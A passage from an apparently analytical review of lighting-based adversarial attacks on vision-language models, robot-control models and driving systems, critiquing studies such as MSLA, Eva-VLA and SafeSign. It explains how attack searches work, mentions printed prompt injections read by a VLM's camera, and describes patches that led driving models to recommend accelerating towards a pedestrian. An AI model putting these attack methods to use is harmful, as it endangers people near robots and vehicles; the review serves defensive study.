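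In *SceneTAP*, Cao, Xing and colleagues (2024) printed misleading words, placed them in real scenes and took new photographs. These photographs misled several VLMs, including ChatGPT-4o. In January 2026, three months before MSLA, *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (Ling, Hu and colleagues) reported a success rate above 80% for printed instructions seen by the camera of a small ground vehicle. Zhao and colleagues cite none of this work.

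All of these attacks exploit the models' ability to read, so the narrower claim that MSLA is the first attack tested on VLMs with real light may still hold.

### A triangle from nine numbers

Two of the nine numbers set the centre of a circle and one sets its radius. Three more are the angles at which the triangle's corners sit on the circle, and the last three are the red, green and blue values of the light. On a circle of radius r centred at (x, y), a corner at angle φ lies at:

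(x + r × sin φ, y + r × cos φ)

For example, a circle centred at (300, 200) with a radius of 80 pixels and angles of 0°, 120° and 240° gives corners at (300, 280), (369, 160) and (231, 160), which form an equilateral triangle. Wang also placed the corners on a circle in the reflected-light attack RFLA, but two of them were always opposite each other, so every triangle was right-angled. MSLA chooses the three angles independently, so its triangles can have any shape.

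The circle's radius can't exceed a fifth of the picture's shorter side. The largest triangle that fits in a circle has an area of about 1.3 × r², so the light covers at most 5% of a square picture, or 4% of a 640-by-480-pixel picture.

### What the search rewards

The search looks for the triangle with the lowest fitness value:

fitness = log(probability of the correct label) − entropy

entropy = −sum over all labels of (probability × log of probability)

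A tiny constant added to the correct label's probability keeps the logarithm finite. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads probability across the labels. It is 0 if one label has all of it and about 4.4 if COCO's 80 labels share it equally. The search therefore aims to make the correct label unlikely and the model uncertain.

Here is an invented example with only three labels, for a photograph of a dog:

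| Picture | "Dog" | "Fox" | "Cat" | Log of "dog" | Entropy | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No triangle | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 | −0.11 | 0.39 | −0.50 |
| Triangle A | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.02 | −0.69 | 0.78 | −1.47 |
| Triangle B | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | 1.04 | −1.73 |

The search ranks B above A because B has higher entropy, although A is much closer to making the model answer "fox". Spreading the model's confidence may still help by giving the search several wrong labels to move towards, but the example shows that it can also steer the search away from the nearest error.

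### Selection, crossover and mutation

Zhao and colleagues use a genetic algorithm, which treats each list of nine numbers as a chromosome and breeds new lists from the better ones. It starts with 50 random triangles and computes the fitness of each. To choose each parent, it draws a few triangles at random and keeps the one with the lowest fitness (tournament selection). Pairs of parents then exchange parts of their lists (crossover), and small random changes (mutation) introduce values that neither parent had.

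| | Centre (share of allowed range) | Radius | Red, green, blue | Angles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent 1 | 0.30, 0.60 | 40 | 255, 40, 40 | 10°, 130°, 250° |
| Parent 2 | 0.70, 0.45 | 70 | 30, 200, 60 | 0°, 90°, 200° |
| Child | 0.30, 0.60 | 40 | 30, 200, 60 | 0°, 90°, 200° |
| Child after mutation | 0.30, 0.60 | 48 | 30, 200, 60 | 0°, 90°, 200° |

If parent 1 did well because of its position and parent 2 because of its colour, the child may combine both advantages. A child with a bad combination will probably lose its tournaments in the next generation. The search ends when the model's top label is wrong or after 200 generations, or about 10,000 triangles. That limit is more than twice ITA's, but each attempt takes far less computation because drawing a triangle doesn't require a diffusion model.

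The group also ran the search with simpler fitness functions. These are the shares of photographs that each model still labelled correctly:

| Fitness function | OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct label | 44% | 16% | 40% | 53% |
| Its logarithm | 31% | 13% | 28% | 39% |
| Logarithm minus entropy | 29% | 11% | 23% | 36% |

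The improvement from the first row to the second is odd. A tournament depends only on which of two fitness values is lower, and taking the logarithm of two probabilities never changes their order, so both searches should choose the same kinds of parents and do about equally well. Differences of 12 to 14 points on three of the models are too large to be plausibly due to chance, so the two versions probably differed in some other way. The second version may have used CLIP's raw score for the label, since the text refers to "logit suppression". Subtracting the entropy lowered accuracy by only another 2 to 5 points, which could be due to chance.

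### Results on ITA's photographs

With the full fitness function, MSLA lowered accuracy from 97% to 29% on OpenCLIP, from 93% to 11% on OpenAI's model, from 98% to 23% on Meta-CLIP and from 98% to 36% on EVA-CLIP. The group reports an attack success rate of 82% on OpenAI's model, but this is the drop in accuracy in percentage points. Among the pictures that each model read correctly before the attack, the success rate is about 70% for OpenCLIP, 88% for OpenAI's model, 77% for Meta-CLIP and 63% for EVA-CLIP.

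EVA-CLIP, the largest of the four, had kept 84% accuracy under ITA, so its apparent resistance to lighting attacks doesn't extend to this one. OpenCLIP, the smallest, did better than the two mid-sized models, so size and robustness have no simple relationship here.

Zhao and colleagues don't report results for random triangles, an important omission because random lamps accounted for about half of ITA's effect on OpenCLIP. Wang tested white triangles on six ordinary image classifiers and found that a random search over position and shape succeeded on 78% to 91% of images, compared with 93% to 98% for particle swarm optimisation. If VLMs are similar, the genetic algorithm may do little better than trying many random triangles.

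Some of the published errors also suggest that the models are labelling the triangle itself. Meta-CLIP labelled a bed "kite", and larger VLMs described a swan as a kite and a tyre as a pink umbrella. A coloured triangle looks a lot like a kite or a folded umbrella, and both are COCO labels. If so, these errors have less to do with changed lighting than with an added shape that resembles something else. A count of the wrong labels would show how common this is.

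### Captions and questions

The researchers tested captions and questions in the same way as for ITA, with pictures optimised against each VLM's CLIP encoder and GPT-4 as the grader:

| Model | Image encoder | Captions, original | Captions, MSLA | Questions, original | Questions, MSLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | OpenAI CLIP | 78.6 | 56.2 | 68% | 24% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | OpenAI CLIP | 72.1 | 56.3 | 64% | 26% |
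| OpenFlamingo | OpenAI CLIP | 70.2 | 41.7 | 45% | 3% |
| BLIP-2 | OpenAI CLIP | 75.1 | 53.9 | 63% | 6% |
| BLIP-2 | EVA-CLIP | 75.0 | 49.9 | 54% | 10% |
| InstructBLIP | EVA-CLIP | 76.5 | 59.4 | 68% | 15% |

Caption scores fell by 16 to 28 points, and the share of correct answers fell by 38 to 57 points. In one example, a model's count of bears changed from three, which was correct, to about 100. In another, a model's reading of a clock changed from 12:43 to 3:00.

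The triangles may account for only part of the drops. The scores for the original pictures match those of Liu and colleagues to the second decimal place. GPT-4's grades vary from run to run, so Zhao and colleagues almost certainly copied the older scores instead of testing the original pictures again. Any difference in the questions, the instructions to the models or the version of GPT-4 would then look like an effect of the attack.

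The lowest scores make this a serious concern. Some of the questions ask for a yes or no, such as whether a pizza is sitting on wood. If a fifth of all the questions were of this kind, a model that guessed without seeing the picture would get about 10% of all answers right from those questions alone. OpenFlamingo's 3% and BLIP-2's 6% would be below that level, even though at least 95% of each picture was unchanged. Running the original and attacked pictures through the same test, with the same grader, would resolve the concern and take little work.

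### Half-opaque colour and projected light

The attack's success depends heavily on the triangle's opacity and size. When Zhao and colleagues varied the opacity, the attack rarely succeeded below 30%, did much better at 50% and levelled off towards 70%. The attack was weak when the radius was limited to a tenth of the shorter side, much stronger at a fifth and stronger still at three tenths, but the group rejected three tenths because the triangle began to look like a broad obstruction. They chose an opacity of 50% and a radius limit of a fifth as a compromise between success and stealth.

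They describe opacity in much the same terms as Wang, for whom full opacity replaces a pixel with the triangle's colour. The usual formula for this is:

blended value = (1 − opacity) × old value + opacity × triangle colour

Projected light instead adds to what the camera already records:

lit value = old value + added light × share reflected

Take a yellow pixel on a banana, with values of 200 for red, 180 for green and 40 for blue, and treat the values as proportional to light. The triangle is pure blue, and the projected lamp is strong enough to double the blue light on the banana:

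| Pixel | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No triangle | 200 | 180 | 40 |
| Half-opaque blue blended over it | 100 | 90 | 148 |
| Blue light projected onto it | 200 | 180 | 80 |
| Projected light, exposure reduced by 10% | 180 | 162 | 72 |

Blending halves the banana's red and green values and turns it blue. Projected light cannot lower either value, and under the lamp the banana stays yellow, only slightly paler. A stronger lamp could match the blended image's blue value of 148, but with red still at 200 and green at 180, the result would be closer to white than to blue.

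Lowering the exposure enough to halve the red on the lit part of the banana would also halve it on the unlit part, so the triangle still wouldn't show less red than its surroundings. Some phones adjust brightness separately in different areas, which could make this difference less clear, but they are unlikely to reproduce the blended picture.

Blending also weakens detail. A zebra's stripes with values of 220 and 20 differ by 200, but only by 100 under a half-opaque triangle of any colour. Under projected white light, the stripes would keep their contrast unless the white ones were clipped. Blending also brightens dark surfaces unrealistically. A half-opaque white triangle raises a value of 20 to about 138, which would take nearly seven times the original light.

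A projector can darken part of an object by lighting the whole object evenly and then dimming the light on that part. Gnanasambandam and colleagues used this method for their projected patterns. In one experiment, they started with a uniform brightness of 140 out of 255 and raised or lowered it from point to point. MSLA projects a single patch of light without an even background, so it can't darken parts of an object this way.

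Partial covering could account for a large share of the digital effect, though how much is unclear. Success rises with opacity, and Wang attributes the same pattern in RFLA to covering, since a more opaque colour hides more of the picture. Zhao and colleagues could test this by repeating the search with the formula for added light. If OpenAI's model then labelled 70% of the photographs correctly instead of 11%, most of the reported effect would come from covering. They could also replace each successful triangle with a grey one of the same opacity to see whether its colour mattered.

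### Videos of real objects

For the physical tests, the group filmed each object, chosen from COCO's categories, with a phone on a tripod. They ran the search on frames from this video, projected a triangle of roughly the resulting shape and colour onto the scene, and filmed again for five to seven seconds. The frame-level success rate is the share of frames in the second video that the model misreads.

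The models misread some real objects, and this is the best evidence in the paper because a camera recorded real projected light. But, as in the shadow videos, the frames are almost identical, so each video amounts to a single trial. A 90% success rate on such a video shows that one triangle worked consistently from one viewpoint, not that the attack works on 90% of objects. The group doesn't say how many objects it tried without success.

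The attack was also tested on the same view used in the search. The camera on a handheld phone or a moving robot would capture the triangle from changing angles and distances. Zhong and colleagues ran a harder test by filming their shadows on signs with a moving camera.

The attack had higher frame-level success rates against EVA-CLIP and OpenCLIP, and Zhao and colleagues name OpenAI's model as an example of those with lower rates. This reverses the digital results, where OpenAI's model lost the most accuracy and EVA-CLIP the least. The order should have been similar if digital blending predicted the effect of real light well. With so few objects the reversal could be chance, but it is another reason not to treat the 11% as an estimate of the effect in a room.

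For captions and questions, Zhao and colleagues give only selected examples. One model described a bowl on a shelf as "a coffee table with a built-in sink", and others mistook a backpack for a vase and a computer mouse for a remote control. Because the researchers chose frames in which the captions were wrong, the examples show that such errors happen but not how often. A mouse and a remote control are also easy to confuse in any light. Asking each model the same question about every lit and unlit video would give an error rate.

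Wang's earlier physical test photographed six printed pictures under eight colours of reflected light, giving 48 photographs for each light source. Three ordinary image classifiers misread 81% of the photographs taken in sunlight and 88% of those taken under a flashlight. This suggests that added light alone can cause many errors, although the test used only flat prints and did not include VLMs.

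Zhao and colleagues say the triangle looks natural, but they didn't ask anyone to rate it, and they left out the naturalness scores that Liu and colleagues had collected with GPT-4o. A sharp-edged triangle of coloured light on a household object seems easy to notice. Gnanasambandam and colleagues concluded that their own projected patterns could not go unnoticed, because a pattern has to be strong enough to overcome losses in the projector and the scene.

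### What the attention maps explain

Zhao and colleagues explain the errors with Grad-CAM, which draws a heat map of the image areas that most support a given label. It measures how strongly each internal feature raises that label's score, then combines the features accordingly. In one digital example, OpenCLIP's map centred on a banana before the attack and on the wheel of a cart afterwards, when the model answered "bicycle". Meta-CLIP's map moved from the bed to the wall when that model answered "kite". The group concludes that the triangle attracts and disrupts the model's attention.

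The maps are weaker evidence than they look, because Grad-CAM highlights the parts of an image that support a chosen label. If the first map is drawn for "banana" and the second for "bicycle", the highlighted area will move to the wheel simply because the label changed. The move then reflects the error but doesn't explain its cause. Wang points out this problem and draws both maps for the original label. Zhao and colleagues don't specify which label they used.

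The attention maps from the physical tests have the same ambiguity. The attack fooled EVA-CLIP and OpenCLIP more often than OpenAI's model, and attention moved away from the object in the first two but stayed in place in OpenAI's model. This pattern would also appear if the maps simply followed the models' answers.

With the label fixed, Wang found that the drawn shape suppressed the areas that had supported the correct answer, and that the attack worked best when the shape lay on those areas. Partial covering explains these results at least as well as the shape drawing attention to itself. Moving the triangle would help separate the two explanations. If it still fools the model from an empty part of the background, it must be adding something misleading, but if it works only on top of the object, it is more likely to be hiding or distorting features the model needs.

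## Robots and driving models under changed lighting

Changed lighting can make a robot fail at a task. In *Eva-VLA*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) searched a simulated workspace for the lamp settings that most disrupted four robot-control models. The weakest model's average failure rate rose from 23.5% to 63%, while the most resistant model's rose from 4% to 12%. There is much less evidence about driving. No published closed-loop test, in which the model's decisions move the car, appears to isolate the effect of glare, darkness or arranged light on a driving VLM.

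### From pictures to movements

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a VLM trained to control a robot. It receives the current camera images and an instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate", and returns one small movement as seven numbers: three for shifting the robot's hand, three for rotating it, and one for opening or closing the gripper. OpenVLA, a widely used VLA, divides the range of each number into 256 steps and predicts a step much as a language model predicts the next word. The robot makes the movement, the cameras take new pictures, and the cycle repeats until the task is done or time runs out.

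This cycle can correct some errors. Suppose the hand moves a fifth of the way towards the cup's estimated position in each cycle, and each estimate is off by about 2 cm to the left or right at random. The errors partly cancel, and the hand typically ends up about 0.7 cm from the cup. But if a fixed lamp shifts every estimate 2 cm to the left, the hand ends up 2 cm to the left, even after many cycles. Errors can also grow, because once the hand has strayed, the pictures show the scene from positions that never appeared in training, so the next movement may be worse. If the hand knocks the cup over, taking more pictures can't undo that.

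### A search for the worst lamp

Liu and colleagues tested the models on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated tabletop tasks in four suites: Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. They used the same search method and light formula as ITA, but with a single lamp, and tried 10 settings per round for up to 50 rounds. They searched for the lamp setting that made the seven numbers differ most from those in normal light, as measured by cosine similarity. Cosine similarity compares directions, so a movement that goes the right way but too far counts as only a small difference.

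These are the average failure rates for lighting alone:

| Model | Normal light | Random lamp | Optimised lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 23.5% | 38% | 63% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 26% | 48% |
| UniVLA | 7.3% | 12.5% | 34.5% |
| π0.5 | 4% | 5% | 12% |

The same search caused more failures when it rotated objects on the table (68% to 88% failure) or placed pictures such as barcodes there (46% to 71%) than when it changed the lighting. The first version of the paper reported failure rates above 60% for every kind of change, but for lighting only OpenVLA reaches that level.

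Errors seem to build up over longer tasks, at least for some models. Under optimised lamps, OpenVLA-OFT completed about 60% of the tasks in the three shorter suites but only 26% of the long tasks. If a long task were equivalent to two short ones in a row, the expected rate would be about 36% (0.6 × 0.6). π0.5 failed about as often on long tasks (12%) as on the others (11% to 14%).

Small differences in these results may be due to chance. Liu and colleagues describe 500 trials per suite, but the failure rates under changed lighting are all whole percentages, which suggests about 100 trials. The rates in normal light probably come from separate tests, since OpenVLA-OFT's 1.7% on one suite would mean 8.5 failures in 500 trials, which is not a whole number. On another suite, UniVLA failed less often with random lamps (5%) than with none (11%).

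It is also unclear how closely the simulated lamp resembles a real one. Liu and colleagues write that it casts shadows as it moves, but their formula describes only a spot that fades with distance. The first version set the spot's radius in pixels, so the program may brighten the camera image instead of lighting the simulated room.

The researchers used a real robot, an AgileX Piper arm with one fixed camera and one on its wrist. They designed three tasks, one for each kind of change, and report that extreme lighting made the arm fail and move jerkily. The main text gives examples of these failures but no failure rates, so it doesn't show how often they happen.

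### Lighting compared with other changes

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, changed seven features of the same benchmark without searching for the worst case. Their lighting changes alter the colour and direction of the light, the strength of reflections, and whether objects cast shadows. Averaging the drops in success rate across their ten models gives this ranking:

| What changed | Average drop, in points | Smallest and largest drop |
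|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 62 | 19 to 91 |
| Robot's starting pose | 60 | 45 to 88 |
| Image noise and blur | 40 | 10 to 70 |
| Object layout | 30 | 15 to 61 |
| Lighting | 30 | 6 to 72 |
| Wording of the instruction | 25 | 14 to 50 |
| Background | 23 | 3 to 65 |

On average, lighting is one of the milder changes, about as damaging as object layout and half as damaging as camera position. But its effect varies widely between models. OpenVLA's success rate fell from 76.5% to 4.4%, while one version of OpenVLA-OFT fell only from 97.6% to 91.6%.

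Fei and colleagues attribute much of this range to wrist cameras because they think lighting affects the close-up view less. OpenVLA-OFT lost 11 points with a wrist camera and 27 without one. When the researchers blacked out the fixed camera, three models still succeeded on 43% to 67% of tasks, but they almost always failed with both cameras black. The wrist view is therefore often enough for the task, but the blackout test did not measure how lighting affects that view, and a lamp aimed at the object could disrupt both cameras.

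The wrist camera may also affect the results in *Eva-VLA*. The paper reports a 4.7% failure rate for OpenVLA-OFT in normal light, the same rate Fei and colleagues give for the version without a wrist camera. If Liu and colleagues tested that version, the usual one with a wrist camera may be harder to disrupt than their results suggest.

Newer models do better on LIBERO-Plus overall. OpenVLA-OFT scored 69.6% across all seven kinds of change. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 80.0% for ABot-M0, which had no extra training for the changes. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% for its own model, 2.1 points above π0.5. Only 1,142 of the benchmark's 10,030 tasks involve lighting, so a high overall score is weak evidence that a model copes with changed lighting.

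### Average and worst case

Average-case robustness is how well a model does across a range of lighting conditions, and worst-case robustness is how well it does under the most damaging one:

average-case failure = mean failure rate over all the allowed lights

worst-case failure = highest failure rate under any allowed light

OpenVLA failed on 95.6% of tasks under the unsearched lighting of *LIBERO-Plus* but on only 63% under the optimised lamps of *Eva-VLA*. For the same set of lights, the worst-case failure rate could not be lower than the rate under unsearched lighting, but the two papers allowed different lights. *LIBERO-Plus* allowed changes to the colour and direction of the light on the whole scene, while *Eva-VLA* moved a single lamp and excluded settings that overexposed or underexposed the image. A search finds the worst light only among those allowed, so 63% is not an upper limit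 on how badly lighting can affect OpenVLA.

An average depends just as much on which lighting changes the test includes. Fei and colleagues first tested a large pool of tasks, then removed those that most models solved and balanced the different kinds of change. The lighting scores of all ten models rose, even though removing easy tasks should have lowered them. They presumably rose because the balancing left fewer of the hardest lighting changes. UniVLA's failure rate under changed lighting fell from 41% to 31% with no change to the model.

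The failure rate also depends on whether the attacker must use the same lamp for every task. If there are ten lamps and ten tasks, and each lamp makes the robot fail a different task, the failure rate is 10% both on average and under the worst single lamp. An attacker who can choose a lamp for each task raises it to 100%.

### One spotlight for every task

Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, set themselves the harder version of this problem, with a spotlight that stays the same for all tasks. Their search adjusts its colour, brightness, height and beam width, and rewards lamps that move the robot's hand far from its normal path or make the task fail. They tested SmolVLA, which they had trained only under LIBERO's standard lighting, for 500 simulated trials per suite. These are its failure rates:

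| Suite | Normal light | Random spotlight | Optimised spotlight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 18.8% | 84.6% | 100% |
| Object | 10.6% | 92.2% | 100% |
| Long | 41.6% | 77.6% | 100% |

At worst, the hand ended up 115.5 cm from its normal path, which could be dangerous for anyone standing near a real arm. But random spotlights already caused most of the failures, so the main problem is that SmolVLA can't handle unfamiliar lighting, even without an attacker. Random lamps barely affected π0.5 in *Eva-VLA*. The difference may come from the model, its training or the stronger light, but the two experiments can't separate these causes.

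Training can help, but it can also teach a robot to ignore colour. After Watanabe and colleagues trained SmolVLA on images with random changes in hue, brightness and other properties, its failure rates under spotlights stayed within four percentage points of those in normal light. The optimised spotlights did no more harm than random ones on two of the three suites, so the group may have optimised them for the original model. The retrained model still succeeded up to 90.5% of the time on grey images, which suggested it had stopped using colour.

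The problem also appeared on a real robot arm, which was told to pick up either a red or a blue ball of the same shape. In normal light, the original SmolVLA succeeded in 78.8% of trials, but the retrained models succeeded in at most 48.8%, about the rate expected from a robot that always grasped a ball but guessed which one.

The group then varied everything except hue in training, a method it calls ChromaGuard. SmolVLA picked the correct ball in 95% of 80 trials in normal light and 88.8% under the spotlight. On a task that doesn't require telling colours apart, it succeeded in only 67.5% of 40 trials under the spotlight, perhaps because it had trained on 50 demonstrations of that task and 240 of the ball task. The real cameras adjusted exposure and colour balance automatically, so these trials are better evidence about working robots than the simulated ones.

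Liu and colleagues retrained π0.5 on their own damaging examples, which lowered its failure rate from 12.3% to 6.3% under optimised lamps but raised it from 4% to 5% in normal light. They didn't test whether the retrained model still used colour.

### Driving models

Researchers already run closed-loop tests of driving VLMs in CARLA, a driving simulator. *SimLingo* (2025) uses 220 short routes in varied weather, and the dataset behind *AppleVLM* (2026) includes noon, sunset and night. But an overall score for mixed conditions doesn't show how much worse a model drives when the sun is low.

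The closest published test measures the benefit of an extra camera and involves no attacker. In *Adding Thermal Awareness to Visual Systems in Real-Time via Distilled Diffusion Models*, Guo, Gong and colleagues (2026) report that combining an ordinary camera with one that records heat made closed-loop driving in poor visibility significantly more robust. Measuring how much darkness itself harms driving would require comparing the same routes by day and by night.

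A study of printed patches provides a useful template for testing driving models under arranged lighting. In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) put the patches on a simulated bus shelter and billboard. Three driving VLMs then recommended the attacker's chosen unsafe action, such as accelerating towards a pedestrian, in 73.5% to 76% of frames, up from 3.8% to 6.3% without the patch. The errors lasted an average of 6.2 to 7.8 consecutive frames, at half-second intervals. That could easily be too long for a filter that ignores only brief mistakes, and a car at 30 km/h travels about 26 metres in the shorter of those times. The study did not test lighting or measure collisions, and its percentages count recommendations in individual frames.

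A lighting version could send a car along the same route twice in the same traffic, once with the sun behind it and once with the sun low ahead. Testing random sun positions would give the average performance, and a search would find the worst position. The simulator would have to reproduce stray light in the lens and the camera's brightness limit, because otherwise a simulated low sun would be much easier to handle than a real one.

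The usual CARLA driving score would be a poor measure of a lighting attack's effect. *SimLingo* points out that the score falls so steeply with each infraction that current models can lose points by completing more of a route. Suppose each infraction halves the score and a car commits one in each fifth of the route. The car scores 0.5⁵, or about 3%, if it finishes the route, but 0.4 × 0.5², or 10%, if glare makes it stop after two fifths. An attack that stopped the car in the middle of the road could therefore appear to improve its driving, so test results should also include collisions per kilometre and unplanned stops.

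## Defences meant to cover more than one lighting attack

Most defences against lighting attacks cover a single attack. Adaptive thresholds help against shadows, adversarial training on light spots against light spots, and polarising filters against retroreflective patches. For example, in *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) attacked sign classifiers with a display that draws patterns in near-infrared light, and proposed camera filters that block this light. They also built a prototype that uses visible colours, which the filters would let through.

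Other researchers have tried to defend against several attacks at once by repairing the image, checking it against other information or training the model differently. The best reported result is 94.7% accuracy across four light attacks, but nobody tested that system against an attacker who knew about the defence.

### Repairing the sign before reading it

Cao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Traffic Sign Recognition*, put a repair step called SafeSign between the camera and the recogniser. One neural network generates images of damaged signs for training, and a second repairs the camera's images of signs in the car.

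The first network takes a clean sign and returns a change for each pixel. A mask of ones and zeros confines the change to certain blocks of the picture:

damaged picture = clean picture + change × mask

With one horizontal and one vertical line, for example, the mask divides the sign into quarters and can damage just one of them. Training gives equal weight to making a recogniser err and to making the changes differ from one another. Without the reward for variety, the network generating the changes kept producing similar damage. The changes don't imitate any particular light. Cao and colleagues reason that all light patches disrupt some or all of a sign's pattern, so a network that learns to undo varied damage should also cope with a laser line or a shadow.

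The second network receives several pictures at once, each 64 by 64 pixels. It extracts features from each picture and weights the colour channels by how much they contribute. An attention module then compares the pictures, gives more weight to the useful ones and merges them into one repaired sign. The training formula rewards any output that the recogniser labels correctly, without comparing it with the clean picture, so the repaired sign need not look like the clean one.

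Cao and colleagues' SafeSign is an add-on that doesn't require retraining the recogniser. But training the repair network this way requires access to the recogniser's internals or a substitute model, and a repair network trained with a substitute may not work for the actual recogniser.

The tests used three recognisers, YOLOv5, LeNet and GoogLeNet, and 3,000 attacked pictures for each of four attacks: infrared spots, laser lines, shadows and projected patterns. The signs came from GTSRB and from Chinese and Persian collections. After repair, the recognisers averaged 94.7% accuracy, close to their 95.8% average on clean signs.

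The group calls this an average improvement of 54.8%, without specifying whether that means percentage points or a relative increase. Accuracy before repair was 39.9% if it means percentage points, or 61.2% if it means a relative increase. Percentage points are more likely because papers in this field usually compare accuracies that way, but the original values appear only in a chart. Passing clean signs through the repair network changes accuracy by less than 0.5% on average.

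The test's main weakness is how it chooses the several "views" of a sign. Cao and colleagues pick them at random from pictures of the same sign type, so six views of a stop sign can show six different signs with damage in different places. Suppose the light covers a random quarter of each picture. The chance that it covers the top left quarter in all six is 1 in 4,096, so the network nearly always has an undamaged view of every part. In a car, the views would be successive frames of one sign, and a real shadow would stay on the same part of it in every frame. Choosing pictures by type also requires knowing the sign's type, which the recogniser is supposed to identify.

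The extra pictures also complicate the comparison with adversarial training. Recognisers trained on all four attacks scored 13.8 points lower than SafeSign on average, but they classify one picture at a time, while SafeSign's accuracy levelled off only at about six pictures per sign.

The attacks in the test were apparently designed to fool only the recognisers. An attacker who knew about SafeSign could treat the repair network and the recogniser as one model and search for light that fools it. A black-box search could be used for this unchanged. Cao and colleagues did not run such a search, so 94.7% is the accuracy against attackers who did not know about the repair.

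### Comparing a sign with past photographs

*Time Traveling to Defend Against Adversarial Example Attacks in Image Classification* (Etim, 2024) proposes a defence that classifies the current camera image and three older Street View photographs from the same location, then uses the label with the most votes. An attacker who shades a sign today can't alter the older photographs.

The test ran LISA-CNN on five US signs. The model misread all five current images, which had simulated shadows, with 78% to 94% confidence. It read all 15 older photographs correctly, so the vote gave the right answer for every sign. A version of LISA-CNN trained on shadows read only two of the five signs correctly.

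The perfect score is weak evidence that the defence works against shadows, because three matching older photographs always outvote the current image, whatever it shows. The experiment therefore mainly tested whether LISA-CNN can read Street View photographs, which are usually taken on clear, sunny days. It also used only five signs, and a defence that works on 80% of signs would succeed on all five about a third of the time.

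The vote gives the wrong answer when a sign has really changed. If a town lowers a limit from 50 to 30, the car reads 30 but the three photographs still show 50. The first new Street View photograph replaces the oldest and ties the vote, and the second gives 30 a majority. The photographs in the test were between eight months and almost three years apart, so the correction could take years.

Etim suggests that the car issue a warning if a sign's current and past labels differ. But a new speed limit would trigger the same warning as an attack. If one sign in 200 has changed since it was last photographed and one in a million is under attack, the system will issue 5,000 warnings about changed signs for each one about an attack. Drivers or software would soon start to discount the warnings.

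A newly installed sign has no past photographs, and some countries have no Street View. Etim proposes a warning in these cases too, which leaves the car with only the current image. The defence also assumes that nobody has tampered with the car's GPS signal, since a car with a false position would retrieve photographs of the wrong place. A car can download the photographs before a trip, but those downloaded automatically are often low-resolution, and capturing better ones by hand is impractical for a whole road network.

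### Guarantees for brightness and contrast

The defences described so far are supported only by test results, which a better attack could overturn. Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no change within stated limits will alter the model's answer. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) develops such guarantees for changes in brightness and contrast, among others.

Their method, transformation-specific smoothing, makes many copies of a picture with randomly altered brightness, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. If that label wins by a wide enough margin, no brightness change up to a certain size can overturn the result. For brightness alone, the guarantee holds when:

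size of the change < (τ ÷ 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))

Here τ is the spread of the random brightness changes, p is a lower bound on the winning label's share of the votes, and q is an upper bound on the runner-up's share. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve.

Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1 and τ is 0.3. If the winner has at least 95% of the votes and the runner-up at most 5%, the guarantee covers any change smaller than 0.49. With 80% and 20%, it covers only changes smaller than 0.25.

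On 500 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday images, an undefended model labelled 74.4% correctly. Attacks that changed the brightness by up to 40% cut this to 18.4%, and attacks that could also change the contrast cut it to zero. The smoothed model's certified accuracy, the share of photographs that it labels correctly and whose label no allowed change can alter, is 70.0% for brightness and 61.4% for brightness and contrast together. The guarantee has a 0.1% chance of error because the method estimates the vote from a sample of 100,000 copies per photograph.

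These results don't extend to shadows or spots, because the guarantee assumes the same change everywhere:

new value = contrast factor × (old value + brightness shift)

If two white letters on a sign both have a value of 80, a shadow on one might lower it to 16 while the other stays at 80. The formula gives equal pixels equal new values, so no factor and shift can produce this image. The guarantee therefore does not cover it, however wide the permitted brightness range. It also does not cover a spot of light, or the edge of a shadow or spot, since the edge exists only because the two sides changed differently.

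Other guarantees hold when pixels change independently, as long as the combined size of the changes (the square root of the sum of their squares) stays within a limit. Shading a third of a 32-by-32-pixel colour picture by 0.3 alters about 1,024 values, for a combined size of about 9.6. When Li and colleagues include independent pixel changes in their certificates, they allow a combined size of 0.05, almost 200 times smaller.

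A guarantee designed for spots may be possible. Li and colleagues certify robustness to rotation by testing a fine grid of angles and proving that the picture changes too little between neighbouring angles to alter the answer. Three numbers describe a round spot of fixed brightness, so a grid with 20 steps for each would contain 8,000 pictures. A triangular shadow needs six numbers, so its grid would contain 64 million. Each picture could need up to 10,000 random copies, so the method would take a very large amount of computation for shadows even if the proof applied to them.

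Later work has mostly extended certification to other changes that affect the whole picture. *GSmooth* (2022) certifies robustness to several kinds of blur and pixelation, and *General Lipschitz* (2023) covers gamma correction, which brightens or darkens midtones more than extremes. Nobody appears to have published a certificate for a cast shadow or a local spot of light.

### Maps and added sensors

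A map can supply the speed limit when the camera misreads a sign, and light on the sign doesn't affect the map. But the limit may have changed since the map was last updated. Temporary limits at roadworks are the hardest case, because the map is then wrong about a limit that the sign shows correctly.

If the map and the camera give different speed limits, a car could obey the lower one. With 50 on the map and a shaded sign that reads as 80, the car would stay at 50. But if roadworks have lowered the limit to 30 and an attack makes the camera read 80, the rule still gives 50. The rule also helps an attacker who wants the car to slow down suddenly, because a false reading of 30 on a motorway would override the map.

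According to *Fool the Stoplight* (2025), the driving software Apollo uses the mapped locations of traffic lights to choose which parts of the camera image to examine. This should make it harder to create a false traffic light elsewhere, but a map can't provide a real light's current colour.

Radar and lidar can find an obstacle in glare but can't read a sign. A lidar with fine enough resolution might tell an octagonal plate from a round one, which could confirm a stop sign. It would not help tell a speed limit of 30 from one of 80, because the plates have the same shape.

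An event camera can help when a scene is too dark for an ordinary camera. *E-VLA* (2026) adds one to a robot-control model. The table shows success rates on a pick-and-place task, first after training only in good light (200 lux) and then after training that included low light:

| Light level | Camera only, good-light training | With event camera, good-light training | Camera only, low-light training | With event camera, low-light training |
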